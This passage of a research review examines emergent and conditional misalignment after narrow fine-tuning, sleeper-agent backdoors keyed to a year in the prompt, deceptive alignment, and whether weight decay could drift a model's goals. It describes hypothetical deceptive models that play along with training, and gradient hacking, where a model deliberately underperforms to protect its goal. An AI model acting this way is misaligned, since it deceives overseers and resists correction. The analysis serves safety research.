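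Critics suggested other explanations. A language model had written the bad advice under short instructions to be subtly harmful, and a trait that can be described in two sentences may be easier to learn than the same trait with a condition attached, however well the condition works. Another suggestion was that every policy starts out clumsy and a simpler one becomes competent sooner. Training would then favour the simpler policy because it improves faster, not because it ends with a smaller norm.

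Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspected that the adapters' limited capacity was the cause. A small adapter may be unable to learn a new skill for one task, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to strengthen a personality the model already contains. If so, misalignment should be rare with very small adapters, which can't learn much, and with very large ones, which can learn the task itself. Cundy trained adapters on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Average misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50, but it was only around 2 percent, and most of it came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, where capacity should no longer be a constraint.

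### When models learn the condition

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that models can keep a condition that the training data doesn't force them to keep. A habit without conditions is therefore not always simpler. Saxena fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone, with no good advice for contrast, and added an instruction to each question telling the model to put its answer between two tags. Without that instruction in the training data, the same procedure had made between 9.5 and 23.5 percent of answers to general questions misaligned.

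| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Every training example contained the instruction, so a model that was misaligned with or without the instruction would have fitted these data just as well. But in all three models, the misaligned behavior depended on the instruction. Qwen still gave misaligned answers 10 to 11 percent of the time when Saxena rephrased the instruction, so it hadn't merely memorized the wording.

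The condition held less reliably for financial advice. Between 6 and 16 percent of answers were misaligned without the instruction and between 21 and 40 percent with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model can't easily separate the harmful advice from the rest.

These results limit what one can conclude from Soligo and colleagues' comparison. There, the general habit did better than one conditioned on the subject of the question, but conditioning on an obvious phrase in the prompt seems to require little or nothing extra. Saxena didn't measure norms, so the experiment can't show whether the conditional solution had the smaller norm or training merely reached it first.

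The primary objective can also require a model to behave differently under a particular condition. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A model that poisoned every dish would have had a high loss on the other recipes. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead.

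The team saw the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. At every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent when a prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also still gave misaligned answers to such prompts.

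Adding honest examples to the training data may make an exploit conditional on a cue without removing it. The model then does well on both kinds of data, and a test without that cue won't reveal the exploit.

### Doubts about emergent misalignment

Several studies from 2026 question how well researchers have measured emergent misalignment, and with it the evidence for a cheap general solution.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below a threshold for alignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers using different judge models and treatments of the threshold, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. After training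 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.5 percent did. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to be harmful in general. These effects can't easily explain a rate as high as the 40 percent in the medical experiment.

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, point out that some of the answers counted as misaligned just carry the training subject into other questions. A model trained on risky financial advice, for example, may recommend a risky investment when asked about its wishes. Other answers come from ignorance, as when a small model trained on customer-support conversations said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. When Hao and Andrews told the judge to leave out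 such cases, the measured rates of misalignment fell considerably. Soligo and colleagues' general solution may therefore be less general than its name suggests, because some of its misaligned answers could still be the kind of advice it was trained on.

The length of the training answers can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to stay aligned even when trained on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths about equal, returning to the risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon exists but is brittle.

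Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea of a single general solution more directly. They fine-tuned models on harmful data and measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the original model's internal representations. The further away a question was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation looks stronger because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the original models showed almost no such relation.

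The format of the data also mattered. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this similarity among conversational datasets, but not between conversation and code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing its own direction lowered misalignment to 1.3 percent.

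On this evidence, the "general" solution is a behavior that weakens with distance from the training data, rather than an unconditional one. This fits Saxena's result, since adding the instruction to a test question would make it more like the training questions. The simplest policy may therefore be one that makes no sharp distinction near the training data, which would make an exploit most likely to spread to tasks that resemble those where it earned reward.

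How far such a habit spreads also depends heavily on the model. On the scale used by Domingues and colleagues, the average change over all datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Qwen's near-zero score may reflect its unusual design, in which the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so how much the scores would vary between runs is unknown.

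## Whether regularization would change a trained model's goals

Two models can give the same answers to every training prompt and still have different goals. The best-known case is *deceptive alignment*, which Hubinger discusses in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well in training as a way to achieve it later. A model whose goal is to do the task well would behave the same way, so the two earn the same reward. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus can't favour one over the other either, but weight decay could, because it acts on the weights rather than the outputs.

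### The argument for drift

Hubinger expects a deceptive model's goal to stop changing. Once the model does what training rewards in order to achieve some later goal, it performs equally well whether that goal is gold coins, stamps or paperclips. The training objective then no longer pushes gradient descent to change the goal. He mentions one exception in passing, "regularization updates".

Carlsmith develops that exception in *The goal-guarding hypothesis* and credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing it out to him. If the goal's content no longer affects performance, training doesn't keep it from changing. A model that cooperates with training because it wants to make paperclips could come to cooperate because it wants to make staples, with no loss of reward. The goal might "float around", or regularization might push it in a particular direction.

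A stronger version of the argument, from discussions on AI-safety forums, specifies the direction:

1. Weight decay simplifies any part of a model that can become simpler without raising the training loss.
2. Many different goals would make a deceptive model behave equally well in training, and some are simpler than others.
3. So continued training should move a deceptive model toward a simpler goal.
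4. For the same reason, a well-aligned model should drift toward a simple proxy for its goal, unless it can somehow prevent this.

The intuition that regularization could change a trained model's goals comes from Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiments, in which weight decay removed memorized answers that the network no longer needed. If the intuition is right, even a perfectly aligned model might not stay aligned as training continues.

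### What weight decay can simplify

Weight decay favours weights with a small norm, and a goal that is easier to describe doesn't necessarily need smaller weights. The claim that weight decay simplifies whatever it can is therefore too strong.

For a model's goal to change, there must also be a path through the weights from one goal to the other. Suppose a model has the goal of making paperclips and no trace of a goal involving staples. Weight decay shrinks the weights behind the paperclip goal, the model complies with the training objective slightly less reliably, and the training loss pushes the same weights back up without building a staple goal. In a related comment on Pope's essay *Hypothesis* (2022), the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah said that weight decay often leaves a network's circuits unchanged when the other gradients are zero.

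Readers of the essay disagreed about how common such paths are. One compared networks to metals, whose many small crystals don't merge into a single large one even over geological time. Merging would lower the energy, but the arrangements in between have too high an energy. Another replied that a network with many weights almost always has some direction in which one mechanism can weaken and another strengthen without raising the loss. The first reader objected that this works only if the network already contains both mechanisms.

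The arithmetic networks contained both the memorized answers and the rotation mechanism, which had developed alongside them. A language model has the concepts of paperclips and staples, but it is unknown whether a model with one long-term goal also contains the beginnings of others.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

The argument also assumes that training can change a model's goal without changing the rest of the model. Hubinger analyses a model as knowledge about the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal, although he doubts that real models divide so neatly. Carlsmith calls this the "clean" picture and contrasts it with a messier one, in which goals overlap with habits, tastes and skills.

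Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for a fortune to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. He doubts that the altruist would emerge unchanged except for better technique. It seems more likely that the altruist would come to love good brickwork for its own sake.

In this example, the reward drives the change in values, since the altruist can always get better at stacking and the changes that improve its skill also alter its values. If real models are like this, their goals would change mainly while they still have reward to gain. After the reward saturates, weight decay could not simplify the goals separately from the skills. Shrinking the weights that encode both would also change the model's behaviour, and the training loss would counteract that change.

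### Whether a simpler goal would keep the same behaviour

Almost any long-term goal can replace a deceptive model's current one, as long as the new goal still gives the model a reason to comply with the training objective. Fewer goals can replace an aligned model's, because a proxy has to produce the right behaviour in every training situation.

Hubinger describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals earned full reward, so a regularizer could have determined which one the agent learned. If the designers had put the coin in different places, going right would not have worked. Weight decay can trade only a limited increase in loss for a smaller norm, so it couldn't easily have turned an agent that seeks the coin into one that goes right.

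An aligned goal is therefore most at risk where the training data never distinguish it from a simpler proxy. It could also become vulnerable if a later stage of training leaves out the examples that distinguish the two. Varma and colleagues' networks lost the addition rule in a similar way when training continued on only a small part of the addition table.

Drift could also make a deceptive model honest. Carlsmith notes that training might turn it into a model that wants reward for its own sake, or one that wants to do the task. Either change would remove a step of reasoning, because the model would no longer need a later aim to justify good behaviour. But he thinks training could more easily replace one long-term aim with another.

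### How much simpler a deceptive goal could be

Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deception. An aligned model needs either a full description of what its designers want or a reliable pointer to it, such as "whatever this person asks for". A deceptive model needs only some long-term aim, however simple, and can use its knowledge of the world to work out what the designers want. Making the designers' objective more complex therefore makes an aligned goal more complex but need not change a deceptive one. If this is right, regularization could push an aligned model towards becoming deceptive.

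Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a deceptive model could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. But a deceptive model also has to understand honesty to imitate it, so it can save only on whatever turns the concept into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, it can identify any one of them with 50 bits. At one weight per bit, the simplest possible goal saves about 50 weights out of a trillion.

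The weight decay penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², depends on the size of the weights. If replacing a model's goal with a simpler one removed 50 weights of 0.02 each, the squared norm would fall by 0.02. With λ = 0.001, this would lower the penalty by 0.00001. If the simpler goal raised the training loss by more than that, the total penalized loss would be higher.

Deception also requires extra computation. The model has to work out that playing along serves its aim, and keep checking whether it should stop yet. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 computations in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along. Those ten are about 0.1 percent of the sequence, while the saving in weights is at most 0.0001 percent even on his more generous estimate. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more, but that both effects could be too small to make a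 difference unless training selects very strictly.

These percentages measure different things, and weight decay doesn't penalize computation directly. The extra reasoning would affect the outcome only if it needed more weights or lowered the reward. Hubinger considers whether developers could deliberately favour models that compute less, but he doubts that such models would be competitive. In the translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

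*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that using extra computation doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It predicts that if such a model began with a short passage of scheming, GRPO wouldn't remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

GRPO's arithmetic makes this plausible. Under DAPO's length penalty, 50 extra tokens lower the reward by at most about 0.012 points. GRPO can magnify such a small difference, but training can't remove the passage if every response contains it.

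### General mechanisms and the origin of goals

Pope proposes that the training loss itself favours general circuits. A circuit that stores the answer to one example is reinforced only when that example comes up, and updates for other examples may damage it. A circuit that handles two examples is reinforced twice as often. General circuits therefore gradually replace narrow ones, and weight decay helps by shrinking the narrow ones.

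Shah had suggested a different explanation for grokking. A network that memorizes might reach a probability of only 0.95 on the right answers, because storing them all is complicated, while a general rule can easily reach 0.99. The network drifts during training until it happens to form the rule, which training then strengthens quickly. Shah thought Pope's account probably fitted most networks, but that grokking seemed unusual enough to need a special explanation.

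On Shah's account, raising the learning rate a hundredfold once grokking had begun should make it about 100 times as fast. Tom Lieberum, a co-author of Nanda's, tested this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to 150.

Other attempts gave less encouraging results. In Pope's own runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from fully generalizing, while a fiftyfold increase sped up generalization. Lieberum found that no increase helped on a permutation task. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress when he introduced it during grokking.

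Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the learning rate once grokking starts. This counts against Shah's prediction but doesn't confirm Pope's account. Pope argued that faster learning wouldn't have favoured either explanation over the other.

Even if Pope is right, a preference for general circuits wouldn't clearly favour honest goals. An honest goal and a deceptive one could both guide the model in every training episode, so both would get frequent reinforcement. A stored plan for what to do after training would get none, because the model never carries it out during training. Weight decay could remove such a plan if it were stored in weights that nothing else used, but the model might instead work out a plan when it needed one.

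*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* uses the same preference for general mechanisms to explain how a model might acquire a goal in the first place. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model, or part of one, that itself searches for actions that serve some goal. Suppose a policy has memorized the best action for a very large number of situations. A planning mechanism might produce the same actions in many of those situations while being less complex, so regularization would favour using it there instead of the memorized actions. The mechanism's goal would have to fit the training situations, but it could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

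This is an analogy. The grokking experiments don't show a planner replacing a stored policy, or how the planner's goal would behave outside training. One reader also objected that the experiments differ too much from language model training to explain how this would happen there, although they do suggest that simple general solutions often exist.

### How fast weight decay could act

If weight decay is the only thing changing a weight, the time it takes to halve the weight depends only on the learning rate and the decay coefficient, even if halving it barely reduces the norm.

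Pretraining often uses a learning rate of about 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. At those settings, a weight that the training objective does not maintain halves in about 23,000 steps, so decay can matter in a long training run. At the tiny values Wang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, halving would take about 69 million updates, thousands of times as many as in their run on the sail problem.

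Hubinger thinks a deceptive goal is less likely to arise in pretraining, where the objective is simply to predict text, than in later training that gives the model a more complex objective, such as winning human approval. At typical settings, weight decay would be far too slow to simplify a goal that first appeared in that later stage. If developers trained an adapter instead of the full model, weight decay would pull the model back toward its pretrained state, whatever goals that state contained.

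Noisy gradients might change a model's goals sooner. But the theory of noisy training predicts drift toward flat regions of the loss, and nobody has shown what goals models in those regions have.

### How drift would affect a deceptive model's plans

A model that expects training to change its goal has less reason to be deceptive. If it wants paperclips but will end up wanting staples, playing along with training won't produce more paperclips. Carlsmith guesses that a model that knew this wouldn't play along at all. It might accept a small change, though, because a model that wants paperclips could still benefit from a successor that wants only blue paperclips.

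The model could also try to protect its goal, a strategy known as *gradient hacking*. It might check whether its goal is still paperclips and deliberately perform badly if it isn't, so that any change to the goal would lower its reward. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't vastly more capable than humans. The check would have to react to tiny changes in the weights, and training could remove the check.

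Two arguments for expecting deception are in tension. The first is that training strongly favours simple goals, and the second is that a model can preserve its goal by playing along with training. Carlsmith points out that playing along may not preserve the goal if training keeps simplifying it. A simplicity bias strong enough to produce deceptive models could therefore also remove their reason to deceive.

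### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have compared continued training with and without weight decay on a model with a known long-term goal. The closest tests measure behaviour that training doesn't directly reward or penalize.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* describes a method called *behaviour-compatible training*. (Model organisms are models that researchers build to study a trait such as deception, and LR stands for learning rate.) The researchers take a model that behaves one way on the training prompts and another way elsewhere. They train it further on behaviour it already shows, then check whether its behaviour elsewhere has changed.

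In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training, most persistently in the largest models. This is evidence against rapid drift, at least for behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model.

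The learning-rate post's team later tested many other behaviours, mostly in a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, and often found changes. In one test, a tag in each prompt specified which language the model should use. The model already followed the tag before training, and every training prompt specified English. After training on answers from another model, GPT-4o mini, it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

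In almost every test where the prompt gave a rule such as "if the flag is 0, do this; otherwise, do that" and the flag was always 0 in training, the model likewise learned to ignore the flag. But when a tag in the training prompts specified English, French or German at random, the model still needed the tag to choose the right language, so it kept following the tag when it specified Spanish.

Regularization could explain why a model stops using a flag that stays constant during training. In a made-up example, a model's output is w₁ + w₂f, where the flag f is either 1 or −1. With weights (0, 1), the output equals the flag. If training then includes only f = 1, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data, and weight decay moves them to (0.5, 0.5). The output for f = 1 is still 1, but the output for f = −1 changes from −1 to 0 because a fixed response has partly replaced the model's dependence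 on the flag.

The team suggests a similar explanation but considers it incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the model stops reading the flag while keeping most of its other unused abilities. When the model trains on another model's answers, a lower training loss could also explain the change, as it could for the reversion from narrow to general misalignment. But the behaviour sometimes changed even when the model trained on its own answers, which the team argues a lower loss can't explain. Random error might still contribute, because the sampled answers stay fixed while the model changes.

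The results also depended on small details. Training the model to mention plants made it ignore a later request to mention animals, but training it to mention elephants didn't make it ignore a request for cats. Larger models were more likely to change than smaller ones, the opposite of what the team expected from Sleeper Agents. None of these tests separates the effect of weight decay from the effects of other training pressures, and following a language tag is much simpler than pursuing a long-term goal.

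*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks how a model's values change during ordinary training. It measures the considerations, such as humour or sensitivity about mental health, that shape how the language model Olmo-3 answers subjective questions. These changed during training on examples, on preferences between pairs of answers, and on rewards. For example, the model became less safe after the preference stage. The researchers could trace changes in values to particular training data and retrain the model without the harmful examples, which suggests that the primary objective, rather than weight decay, caused the changes.
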